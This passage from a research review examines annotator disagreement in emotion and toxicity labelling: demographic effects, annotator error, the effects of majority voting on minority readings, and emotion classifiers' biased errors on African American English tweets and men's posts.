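Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual annotators' ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings that 5,002 Americans had given to 22,360 online comments, and reduced each rating to toxic or not toxic. Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, so all women, for example, shared one. A control version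 kept the group layers but assigned annotators to groups at random.

The real groups did no better than the random ones. Macro-F1 was about 0.68 for men's ratings and 0.62 for women's in all three versions, and no difference was significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

The basic model had already learned from each annotator's own ratings, and a person's usual rating level includes whatever they share with their group. In the invented study, too, somebody who knows an annotator's habits gains nothing from learning their age. The experiment therefore shows only that demographics are redundant when an annotator's past ratings are available. It leaves open whether demographics help predict a new annotator's ratings.

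*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions for people who were not in the training data. The study combined five American datasets, on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, the safety of chatbot conversations, and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. It trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, to predict each person's rating. The model received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for the annotator, or both.

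When the model was tested on new texts rated by annotators seen in training, demographics improved its predictions on all five tasks. Using each annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number did not substantially improve them further. Demographics made almost no difference when the model was tested on annotators who were not in the training data.

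Demographics improved predictions for familiar annotators but not for new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics to recognize individuals. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so his demographics are enough to identify him. To test their explanation, the researchers compared annotators with unique profiles to those with common ones. Demographics improved predictions mostly for annotators with unique profiles and brought no consistent gain for the others.

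These results do not rule out small group effects. Apart from the sentiment data, each dataset had between 86 and 354 annotators for training, which is a small number for learning how groups differ. If real effects are the size that Hu and Collier measured, even a model that learned them perfectly would improve only slightly. Still, a short demographic profile will probably do little to help a developer predict what a new annotator will say.

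However, Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues (2025) found that adding demographics generally improved their model across four datasets in *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, their entry in a competition on predicting disagreement. Two of the datasets had only four annotators each, so age, gender, nationality and education could easily have identified individual annotators, which may explain the improvement. That explanation is less convincing for the other two, on irony and sarcasm, which had many annotators.

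### Four kinds of disagreement in emotion labels

If demographics explain so little of the disagreement, the rest must have other causes. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) looked for recurring patterns in individual answers. They started with the three annotators' labels for *The Old Man and the Sea*, then examined GoEmotions and the English part of BRIGHTER, a dataset in which annotators rated the strength of six emotions from 0 to 3. They call the patterns "signatures" because the data show how people disagreed but do not prove why.

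**Overlapping categories.** The two annotators who labelled most of the Hemingway book listed the same emotion first for 42% of passages and had at least one emotion in common for 62%, so much of their apparent disagreement was partial agreement. Their other disagreements followed a pattern. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.41 times as often as usual. When the first chose fear, the second chose anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual. But each annotator gave both fear and anticipation to the same passage less often than expected by chance. They apparently treated the two emotions as alternative readings of the same passage, as one might with a scene of approaching danger.

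Annotators also differ in how many labels they use and which ones they combine. One of these two annotators never marked anger and joy together, while the other combined them 1.31 times as often as expected.

GoEmotions has enough annotators to study such habits on a larger scale. For each comment, Öhman and colleagues compared the number of labels an annotator chose with the average for the comment's other annotators, then averaged these differences over all of the annotator's comments. Among 76 annotators, the results ranged from −0.235 to +1.936 labels per comment, with the second highest at +0.708. Half of the annotators fell between −0.121 and +0.096, so most chose about as many labels as their colleagues, but a few chose far more.

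Even after the researchers adjusted for the number of labels, some annotators often combined one pair of similar emotions, such as sadness and grief or joy and excitement, but kept another pair apart. Nationality cannot account for these differences, because all of these annotators came from India.

The third Hemingway annotator left most passages blank, and these blanks account for most of her apparent disagreement with the other two. Her macro-F1 with each of them was only 0.08 over the whole book, but 0.39 and 0.38 on the 184 passages she labelled. The higher figures can't serve as corrected values for the whole book, because the other two annotators also agreed better with each other on those passages (0.49, compared with 0.38 over the whole book), which may mean that she labelled only the clearer ones.

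GoEmotions annotators could also avoid a choice by marking a comment as very unclear. Some never did this, while one did so for about 12.6% of comments. A dataset should not store this answer as "no emotion", because it does not mean that the comment has none.

Two people can disagree about whether a text is sad at all, or agree that it is sad and disagree about how sad. BRIGHTER's scale lets researchers measure these separately. Öhman and colleagues measured disagreement about presence on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (annotators are evenly split). It averaged 0.222 for anger and 0.457 for fear. They used a different scale for disagreement about strength among annotators who saw the emotion. This varied much less, from 0.166 for happiness to 0.217 for sadness.

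The figure for anger may be low partly because anger is rare. If few texts contain an emotion, annotators will mostly agree that it is absent, which lowers the average.

Once researchers merge the answers, these patterns are hard to tell apart. Öhman and colleagues illustrate this with three sets of answers that produce the same vote shares.

| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Fear | Anticipation |
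|---|---|---|---|---|
| fear and anticipation | fear | "no emotion" | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| fear | fear | anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| fear and anticipation | fear | blank, counted as "no" | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the top row, one person sees both emotions and another sees none. In the middle row, everyone sees exactly one emotion, but they disagree about which. In the bottom row, one person did not answer. The soft labels are identical in all three rows, and a majority vote returns "fear" each time. A developer who has only the merged labels cannot tell whether to clarify the categories, accept two readings or ask the third annotator to give the missing answer.

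### A different view or a mistake?

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. An annotator may misread a sentence, misunderstand the instructions or click the wrong box. Comparing a label with the majority does not show whether it is a mistake, because an unusual reading can be sound and several people can make the same mistake.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked annotators to judge their own work instead. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a sentence to explain each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names and marked whether each made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

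One text, for example, mentioned a newspaper price as low as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator concluded that the price could be as much as $5, explaining "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". On the second reading, all four annotators rejected this, including the one who wrote it.

By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels given to the pairs (14.7%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa. Keeping a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted its explanation raised agreement to 0.69. But most of the variation consisted of answers that people were prepared to defend. After annotators had withdrawn their own errors, the pairs still had 1.5 labels each on average, down from about 1.8.

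These figures come from pairs chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them, so the figures should not be applied to ordinary data. The method also has weaknesses. A person who misunderstands the instructions may do so twice, and another annotator may give up a reasonable reading after seeing three explanations against it.

For emotion, the method would suit questions about what a text expresses. It is less suitable for questions about what annotators feel, because someone who finds a joke funny but doesn't a month later was not necessarily wrong the first time.

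Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, using a statistical model that separates the difficulty of the text, the annotator's habits, the annotator's own interpretation and momentary noise. When they treated the consensus as correct, the odds of an "error" were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for others. When they instead treated each annotator's later judgement as correct, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. People who differed from the majority on an ambiguous pair usually stood by their answer. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify which pairs were ambiguous.

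Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe these data better than a single truth does. Their evidence, from only four annotators, is mixed. Whether annotators accepted an explanation depended heavily on who was judging, but some may have been stricter without interpreting anything differently. The difficulty of the pair mattered almost as much. Certain pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasoning more often than expected, but this effect was smaller, and the researchers acknowledge that a shared shortcut could produce it.

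A cheaper check is to ask the same person about the same text twice, since a stable view is more likely to recur than a slip. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. Age, gender and other fixed traits cannot explain the disagreement that this inconsistency produces.

Where annotators use a rating scale, the size of a disagreement may also hint at its cause. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), ratings in neighbouring categories usually reflect a minor difference over where to divide the levels, while distant ratings often suggest a misreading. For emotion, a large gap is only a reason to recheck the labels, because "Great, another Monday" can seem very happy to one reader and very unhappy to another who takes it as sarcasm.

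The share of disagreement due to error varies between tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose the better of two answers from a language model. The analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements to pure error. Results from chatbot comparisons or inference tasks can't be used to estimate the share for emotion labels.

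### Effects that an average can hide

Defenders of demographic analysis can reply that a small average effect may hide large differences on some texts. If older annotators rated one text in ten a full point higher than younger ones and rated the rest the same, the average difference would be only 0.1 points. An additive model like Hu and Collier's would leave most of this effect in the residual. Effects in opposite directions could cancel out in the average.

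In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for such effects in four datasets of harmful language. They examined the annotators' characteristics, features of the texts such as the number of hateful words, and combinations of the two, while allowing for some annotators being generally harsher than others. One dataset contained the Reddit comments for which Pei and Jurgens had reported differences by age and ethnicity.

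In those comments, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own. Maurer and colleagues suggest this may be because they accounted for harsher raters, which the original analysis did not. But their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could also have removed a small but real difference.

Age still interacted with one feature of the comments, hateful words. These words had little influence on younger annotators' ratings, but their influence increased with age. Averaging over all comments would understate this difference, which matters most to a moderator dealing with insults. Men and women also responded differently to comments containing people's names.

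The same annotator trait can also have opposite effects on different kinds of text. Maurer and colleagues cite earlier work in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Averaging over both kinds of text could make annotators' politics appear to matter little.

Separate comparisons by age, race and gender could also hide differences specific to a combination of groups, such as young Black women. Maurer and colleagues report effects of such combinations, but the patterns varied considerably between datasets. With thousands of possible effects, some may also be due to chance in one sample. In *Beyond Demographics*, the model received age, gender, race and education together, so it could have learned their combinations. Its predictions for new annotators still hardly improved,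 although it had few examples of rare combinations to learn from.

The closest evidence for emotion is the film-clip study by Luo and colleagues, in which labels depended on ethnicity for only a few combinations of clip and emotion. Detecting these differences took hundreds of sets of labels per clip. GoEmotions has three to five annotators per comment, which is too few to reveal a group difference confined to a few comments.

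## What does majority voting remove, and whose judgements are lost?

When only three to five people label each comment, a majority vote can easily discard a reading that many people share. The discarded answers include careless mistakes as well as sincere minority readings.

### The arithmetic of small panels

Suppose that 20% of a large pool of annotators would see anger in a certain comment. A researcher picks three of them at random, they answer independently, and the comment gets the label "anger" only if more than half of them see it. The probability that at least two of the three do is

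3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4%. With five annotators it falls to 5.8%, and with nine to 2.0%. Researchers often add annotators to make labels more reliable. The labels do become a more reliable guide to what most of the pool sees, but the reading of the other fifth almost disappears.

This happens because the threshold rises with the size of the panel. If two votes were always enough, as in GoEmotions, a random panel of five would return "anger" 26% of the time.

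Suppose a fifth of the annotator pool belongs to a minority group, and 60% of that group see anger, compared with 20% of everyone else. Then 28% of the whole pool see anger.

| Panel drawn from | Share who see anger | "Anger" with 3 annotators | With 5 | With 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody else | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| The whole pool | 28% | 19.1% | 13.8% | 7.6% |
| The minority group | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

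A mixed panel of three chooses "anger" 19% of the time, while a panel from the minority group chooses it 65% of the time. Larger panels widen the gap. These figures assume that annotators are selected at random and answer independently, but in practice a few annotators may label a large part of a dataset.

The vote also hides disagreement within each group. Among 100 people from this pool, 12 members of the minority group and 16 of the others see anger, so most of those outvoted belong to the larger group. A separate vote for the minority group would usually return "anger", which would not represent the 40% of its members who see none.

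### Which annotators disagree with the majority label?

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how closely real annotators matched the majority. They used three datasets: GoEmotions, sentiment data collected by Díaz and colleagues, and 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 people had checked for hate speech. The eight yes-or-no tasks covered six emotions, hate speech, and whether a text is positive or negative. They kept a label if at least half of a text's annotators had chosen it, then calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's answers and the majority labels for the same texts.

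For disgust, 27 of the 82 GoEmotions annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. A classifier trained on these majority labels would learn to label disgust in a way that a third of the annotators often disagreed with. Agreement was more even across annotators for joy and, to some extent, for sadness. In the sentiment data, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators also had very low agreement with the majority. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the majority label.

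But an annotator can have a low kappa without having a different idea of disgust. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, report that the annotators chose each of these six emotions for only 1.6% to 4% of comments on average. In the training portion of the data, 29 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 comments, and six of them fewer than 100. Someone who reads 90 comments may mark disgust two or three times, so one unusual answer can change their kappa a lot. People who simply tick more emotions than others, a habit Öhman and colleagues measured in the same dataset, will also lose many votes.

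Prabhakaran and colleagues could compare demographic groups only in the sentiment data. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, and Black annotators 0.37 (p = 0.03). They found no significant difference between men and women. Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, and these differences were not significant either.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27). If kappas are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator in about 55% of pairs. The reported test also implies about 2,390 data points, although there were only 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers left out groups with fewer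 than 50 members, such as the two Middle Eastern annotators, although a majority vote can most easily overrule the smallest groups.

This result concerns sentiment, not emotion. Without demographic details for the GoEmotions annotators, nobody can check whether the 27 who disagreed about disgust shared an age, gender or region.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, makes the much broader claim that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. A vote favours whichever readings are most common among the annotators, so the claim may be true where most of them are Western, White men. But GoEmotions' annotators were Indian, and Ding and colleagues' were mostly female.

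The people who understand a text best are sometimes rare in the annotator pool. Davani and colleagues cite a study of tweets about gangs, in which annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. If such people make up 5% of a crowdsourcing pool, they will form a majority on a random panel of three less than 1% of the time.

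Research on unsafe content suggests one possible remedy. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models of how each demographic group judges texts with a model trained on majority labels. It finds texts that some groups consider harmful but that the majority model would not learn to flag, and proposes adding underrepresented groups' rules to that model. These rules can only make the model label more texts as unsafe. A moderator may prefer too much caution to too little, but emotion detection has no equally safe kind of error, since reporting anger that most readers do not see can also cause harm.

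### Different panels, different labels

Majority voting can also produce contradictory labels even when no annotator contradicts themselves. Davani and colleagues describe two posts that contain the same phrase. Most of the first post's annotators find the phrase offensive, but most of the second post's annotators do not. The majority vote therefore labels only the first post as hate speech, although the two have similar content.

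Separate panels could often give the same phrase conflicting labels. Suppose that 40% of the pool read a certain phrase as angry wherever it appears. A random panel of three would label it "anger" by majority vote 35% of the time, so two separate panels would disagree in about 46% of cases (2 × 0.352 × 0.648). With panels of nine, they would still disagree in 39%. If only 20% of the pool read the phrase as angry, increasing the panel size from three to nine would reduce conflicts much more, from 19% to 4%, but only because the minority reading would almost never win.

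A classifier trained on such labels has to learn from near-identical texts with opposite answers. Davani and colleagues instead trained a model on the Gab posts to predict each annotator's answers separately, then took the majority vote of those predictions. Its F1 score against the majority labels was 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained directly on the majority labels. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels held the second model back, but say this needs further investigation. Results for the six emotions in GoEmotions were mixed, and the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

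*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also suggests, from experiments on sentiment and emotion, that merging annotators' answers before training may add noise to the labels. But a model trained on individual answers has more information to learn from, so a higher score does not show that contradictory labels caused the problem.

### Recordings that disappear

When no answer wins, many researchers discard the item. In the doctoral thesis *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) measured how much data is lost from four public collections of recorded speech under a majority rule (more than half of the votes) and a plurality rule (the most votes). The table gives the share of recordings without a winner and the share of individual ratings that each rule removes. The removed ratings include those of outvoted listeners on the recordings that remain.

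| Collection | Recordings lost: majority | Recordings lost: plurality | Ratings lost: majority | Ratings lost: plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 9.2% | 4.6% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| IEMOCAP | 31.4% | 25.3% | 49.4% | 45.7% |
| CREMA-D | 35.8% | 8.6% | 53.0% | 40.6% |
| MSP-PODCAST | 44.8% | 19.9% | 59.9% | 49.2% |
| MSP-IMPROV, secondary emotions | 54.2% | 12.3% | 76.9% | 56.7% |
| MSP-PODCAST, secondary emotions | 92.0% | 33.7% | 97.0% | 78.1% |

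The extreme losses in the last row probably occur because listeners can choose several secondary emotions, but an emotion still needs more than half of all votes. If five listeners choose anger and each adds a different second emotion, anger gets five of the ten votes and fails, even though every listener chose it.

GoEmotions lost only about 6% of its comments under its two-vote rule, but Demszky and colleagues consider those comments especially valuable, as they probably include the most ambiguous ones.

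Chou proposes an "all-inclusive rule", which keeps every recording and gives it soft labels. Suppose two listeners choose neutral, two choose angry and one chooses sad. No emotion wins under either the majority or the plurality rule, so both discard the recording. The all-inclusive rule labels it neutral 0.4, angry 0.4 and sad 0.2. The rule also appears in a journal article, *Minority Views Matter* (Chou, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024).

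The name is slightly misleading, since a single listener's vote can still be ignored at the testing stage. To calculate F1 scores on the full test set, Chou counts an emotion as present only if its share of the votes is greater than one divided by the number of categories. The one vote for sadness therefore has no effect with four categories, where the threshold is 0.25, but would count with eight, where it is 0.125.

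In 18 experiments, Chou trained classifiers on the recordings that each rule keeps. The experiments combined the six rows above with three ways of using the labels. The table shows the average macro-F1 scores.

| Training recordings | Tested on recordings with a majority | Tested on all recordings | Tested on recordings without a plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0.408 | 0.355 | 0.335 |
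| Plurality rule | 0.419 | 0.410 | 0.395 |
| All-inclusive rule | 0.405 | 0.417 | 0.402 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because Chou scored the first test as a choice of one emotion and the other two as choices of several. On the full test set, most of the improvement came from adding recordings with a plurality but no majority. Adding the tied recordings as well raised the score by only 0.007.

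The all-inclusive rule gave the best result on the full test set in 14 of the 18 experiments. But for the main emotions in MSP-PODCAST, the largest collection, training on plurality recordings did better in two of the three experiments, in one case by 0.403 to 0.330. On recordings with a clear majority, the all-inclusive rule was best in only 7 of the 18, so a developer who cares mainly about emotions that most annotators agree on would gain little from it.

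The all-inclusive rule also provides more training data, which could explain its advantage. When Chou used 32,831 recordings from MSP-PODCAST under each rule, the scores on the full test set were 0.366 for majority, 0.380 for plurality and 0.387 for all-inclusive training. Ambiguous recordings seem to help slightly even when the amount of data is the same.

Removing recordings without a majority label from the test set has a larger effect. Classifiers trained on majority recordings scored 0.408 on other majority recordings, but 0.315 when the test also included recordings with only a plurality. A company that reports the first score will overstate to customers how well its product works, since users will also express emotions that listeners disagree about. Chou leaves differences between demographic groups to future work, so these losses cannot be linked to listeners of a particular age,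 gender or race.

### How many votes should a label need?

The threshold matters even more when annotators report their own feelings. Haider, Eger and colleagues (2020), in *PO-EMO*, asked ten crowd workers which emotions they felt on reading each of 59 English stanzas, from a list of nine suited to poetry, including nostalgia, suspense and awe. The researchers repeatedly drew two groups of five from the ten workers, required between one and five votes for a label, and measured how well the two groups' labels matched.

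| Votes needed out of 5 | Average kappa between the groups | Average number of stanzas with a given emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| 5 | −0.04 | 1.3 |

Requiring three votes, an ordinary majority, gave the best average agreement, but raising the threshold from one vote to three removed 83% of the labels. Few of the removed labels can have been misreadings of the poem, since the workers were describing their own reactions, though some were probably careless clicks.

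No single threshold suited every emotion. Kappa for sadness was highest with three votes (0.52) and for humor with two (0.46). For nostalgia it was 0.23 with one vote and about zero with more. People presumably become nostalgic about different things, and a majority rule keeps the nostalgia label on only about two of the 59 stanzas. Annoyance had the highest kappa, 0.66 with three votes, but at that threshold it too appeared on only one or two stanzas. A researcher who chose the threshold by kappa alone could end up with high agreement on labels that rarely occur.

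### What minority labels contain

Counting the labels a vote removes does not show whether they were worth keeping. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined the losing labels in two datasets of posts annotated for sexism. They built one version of each dataset from the majority label and another from the label the fewest annotators chose. By "minority" they mean the less common answer, not an annotator's social group.

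One dataset, EDOS, divides sexist posts into 11 types. Pandya and colleagues looked at five that are easy to overlook: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for mistreating individual women. These five made up 10.9% of the majority labels and 26.1% of the minority labels. In one post, the writer praised a woman's "stunt work" after she had driven into a garage door. The majority chose a more obvious category, while the minority label was "backhanded compliment". Annotators could choose only one type for each post, so a minority label is not necessarily wrong.

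Part of the rise from 10.9% to 26.1% is automatic. Whenever annotators disagree, the minority version takes the less popular answer, which tends to make rare categories more common. Even random clicks would have this effect, since if people clicked evenly across the 11 types, the five overlooked ones would receive 45% of the clicks. The rise therefore does not show that the minority annotators were more perceptive.

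Pandya and colleagues took, from each dataset, 100 posts on which annotators disagreed, and an expert judged whether the minority label was defensible. The expert found it defensible in 76% of the EDOS posts and 69% of those in the other dataset. The verdict of GPT-3.5, an older language model, matched the expert's in 87% of cases. The standard was generous, since a label counted as valid if someone could explain and justify it, but roughly a quarter to a third of the minority labels still failed.

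The choice of labels also affected what classifiers learned. In the second dataset, 31% of posts were sexist by majority label and 34% by minority label. A classifier trained on the majority labels called 28% of posts sexist, while one trained on the minority labels called 49% sexist. A difference of three percentage points in the labels became one of about 20 points in the classifiers' output. Pandya and colleagues warn that training on minority labels can make a classifier find sexism too often, so reversing the vote is not a solution. An emotion classifier trained this way could similarly report grief or disgust too often because a few annotators did.

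### The case for voting

A majority vote removes most careless answers. Suppose nobody sees anger in a comment, but each annotator ticks it by mistake 5% of the time. A majority of three annotators would then choose "anger" in only 0.7% of cases. If the researchers kept every label that anyone chose, the mistaken label would survive in 14%. But the vote removes minority readings in the same way, and checks that separate them from accidents, such as asking annotators to review their own answers, take more time and money.

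Voting can also extract a useful signal from answers that look chaotic. In the poetry study, Haider and colleagues compared the crowd's most popular emotions with the labels of trained students. For sadness, agreement between the two (kappa) rose from 0.47 with four crowd workers to 0.65 with ten. The average for all emotions was still only 0.24 with ten workers, well below the students' 0.70 agreement with each other. But the students had received feedback on their disagreements and instructions to follow earlier agreed labels when in doubt, so their high agreement partly reflects training. The students' dataset, which covered many more poems in two languages, cost about €3,500. The researchers concluded that a cheaper crowd could replace the students to a certain degree.

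According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), majority voting assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and skilled and make errors at random. Methods that give more weight to annotators who seem more reliable can produce better labels, but a simple vote is often hard to beat. The assumption of random errors is reasonable for accidental clicks but fails when a fifth of annotators consistently see anger where the rest see none. Weighting the votes may then make matters worse, because a method that judges reliability by how often people agree with others will give the least weight to a person who consistently holds an unusual view.

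## Do emotion classifiers make more mistakes about some groups?

Majority voting overrides some annotators' labels, but a classifier that makes more mistakes about some groups affects the people whose texts it labels. To look for such mistakes, researchers need texts by different groups of writers, along with labels they trust more than the classifier's. One recent study used labels from readers who speak the writers' dialect, and another used labels from the writers themselves.

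### Anger in African American English

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. They started with 5.8 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 and kept 2.7 million after removing very short tweets and those with links.

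The researchers did not know the writers' race, so they measured how much each tweet used features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). A program searched for features such as a missing "is" ("She a nurse"), "be" for habits ("I be out every Friday"), "done" for completed actions, and slang such as "finna". It scaled each feature from 0 to 1 and averaged the results to get the tweet's dialect density. Tweets with a density of at least 0.07 counted as AAVE. Density was higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.68), which suggests the measure works reasonably well. It does not identify any individual writer's race, since many Black people do not write in AAVE and other people use some of its features.

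Twelve annotators then labelled a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them AAVE, marking each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. Three were in-group annotators, African Americans fluent in AAVE, and nine were out-group annotators who did not speak it. All annotators' labels counted except on the AAVE tweets, where only the in-group labels did. Dorn and colleagues call the resulting labels "silver" because three people cannot represent a whole community.

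The table shows results for the four best-performing models. SpanEmo and RobertaGo are emotion classifiers, GPT-4o-mini is a small language model from OpenAI, and Latimer is a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on texts such as oral histories and community publications. The miss rate is the share of joyful tweets in which the model did not detect joy. Each ratio is the rate for AAVE tweets divided by the rate for the other tweets.

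| Model | False positives for anger, all tweets | Ratio, AAVE to other | Misses for joy, all tweets | Ratio, AAVE to other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 | 11% | 1.8 |
| RobertaGo | 15% | 2.3 | not given | not given |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 | 9% | 4.0 |
| Latimer | 11% | 2.6 | 8% | 3.5 |

Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo wrongly reported anger in 60% of those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 25% of the others. All the models except SpanEmo also falsely reported disgust at least twice as often in AAVE tweets as in the others.

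The anger result is based on several hundred tweets, too many for the gap to be due to sampling chance. The fourfold ratio for joy is less certain because GPT-4o-mini's precision and recall imply that the sample had roughly 250 joyful tweets, and a 9% miss rate is only about 22 tweets in total.

### How far can the AAVE result be trusted?

The labels for AAVE tweets depend on very few people. Two in-group annotators labelled 76% of these tweets, and one labelled the rest. Four of the 12 annotators were also authors of the paper, so they presumably knew the study's aims. However, the in-group annotators agreed well about anger, which supports the labels. Their kappa was 0.71, compared with 0.50 among the out-group annotators.

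The comparison also relied on different annotators for the two sets of tweets. In-group annotators alone decided the labels for AAVE tweets, while a mixed group averaging 3.4 people per tweet decided the others. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but it is unlikely to have created the gap. In-group annotators marked anger more often than out-group annotators did in both sets, and more anger labels leave fewer chances for a false positive, so using only in-group labels for AAVE should have made the models look better on it.

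SpanEmo's very high false positive rates are partly due to the low threshold the researchers chose. They counted an emotion as present if the classifier scored it at least 0.05 out of 1, which produces many false positives of every kind. For example, SpanEmo reported joy in 54% of tweets without it. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false positives on both sets and might also change the ratio. GPT-4o-mini returned labels without using this threshold, and its ratio for anger was even higher.

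Swearing may explain much of the gap. Dorn and colleagues estimated how strongly each dialect feature was associated with the labels from people and models. For the n-word, the average strength was 0.17 for in-group annotators, 0.20 for the models and 0.29 for out-group annotators. For words such as "random-ass", it was 0.17 for in-group annotators, 0.24 for the models and 0.21 for out-group annotators. Speakers of AAVE often use these words in jokes or between friends, and the models apparently treated them as signs of hostility. But both features raise a tweet's dialect density, so the AAVE sample contains more profanity by design. A comparison with equally profane tweets in other kinds of English would show how much of the gap comes from the rest of the dialect.

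The models' labels matched those of out-group annotators more closely than those of in-group annotators for joy, anger and disgust, though not for love. This does not show where the models' errors came from, because the out-group annotators did not label the models' training data. The models may have learned to predict too much anger and disgust in AAVE from the labels of outsiders who see too much of both. This explanation fits the data for disgust, which out-group annotators marked in AAVE tweets more often than in-group annotators did. It fits anger less well, because the out-group annotators marked anger less often. They and the models may instead have marked anger in the wrong tweets, such as those with friendly swearing.

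Dorn and colleagues then ran the models on the full collection and compared 272 neighbourhoods. Predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (r = 0.27) and fell with the share of White residents (r = −0.51). A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods. Both correlations are medians across several models, including two language models whose agreement with human annotators was close to chance. The medians exclude GPT-4o-mini and Latimer because the researchers could afford to run them on only 2,500 tweets.

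Classifier error also may not explain the whole correlation. SpanEmo's published error rates imply that the silver labels mark anger in nearly half of the AAVE tweets and about one in eight of the others. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have found more anger in the AAVE sample. The same may be true of the neighbourhoods, but there are no human labels at that level to separate real anger from the models' mistakes.

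### Men's emotions are harder to detect

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* relies on the mood tags that writers chose for their own posts on TalkLife, a social network where people discuss their feelings. The researchers analysed 1.7 million posts from 146,883 people who gave their gender as male or female. The posts were tagged with 16 moods, from "lonely" to "excited".

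The researchers preregistered their plan for eight tools (five trained classifiers and three word lists) and later added nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. To compare tools with different emotion lists, they reduced every output to positive, negative or neutral. If someone tagged a post "angry" and the tool returned fear, this counted as correct because both are negative. A tool was wrong if it returned the opposite sentiment or called an emotional post neutral.

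Errors of the first kind were more common for men. The researchers tested both versions of one of the eight tools, making nine in all, and compared men's and women's error rates separately for positive and negative posts. Men's rates were significantly higher in all 18 comparisons. For individual moods, men's rates were significantly higher in 115 of 144 comparisons, and women's were never significantly higher. The language models showed the same pattern. These comparisons all use the same posts, though, so they are not 144 separate confirmations.

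The researchers expressed the size of the gap as the false difference it could create. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of women's sad posts and 36% of men's, and that men and women are sad equally often. It will detect 70 of every 100 sad posts by women and 64 by men, so women will appear to be sad 9.4% more often (0.70 / 0.64 − 1). This false difference was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood, and the highest was about 50%. Averaged across models, it was 24% for "excited", 17% for "furious" and 16% for "lonely", but only 5% for "angry" and 4% for "annoyed".

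These percentages apply when one group is all women and the other all men, but most comparisons are less extreme. If one group is 60% women and the other 40%, the false difference in the example shrinks from 9.4% to 1.8%. Researchers often report much larger changes, such as a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died. The false difference could still mislead someone who compares a mostly male forum with a mostly female one.

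A mood tag records how the writer felt, which the text may not show. When a man tags "Goodnight everyone" as sad, the post contains no sign of sadness for a classifier to detect. If men write such posts more often than women, the error rate for men will be higher however good the classifier is.

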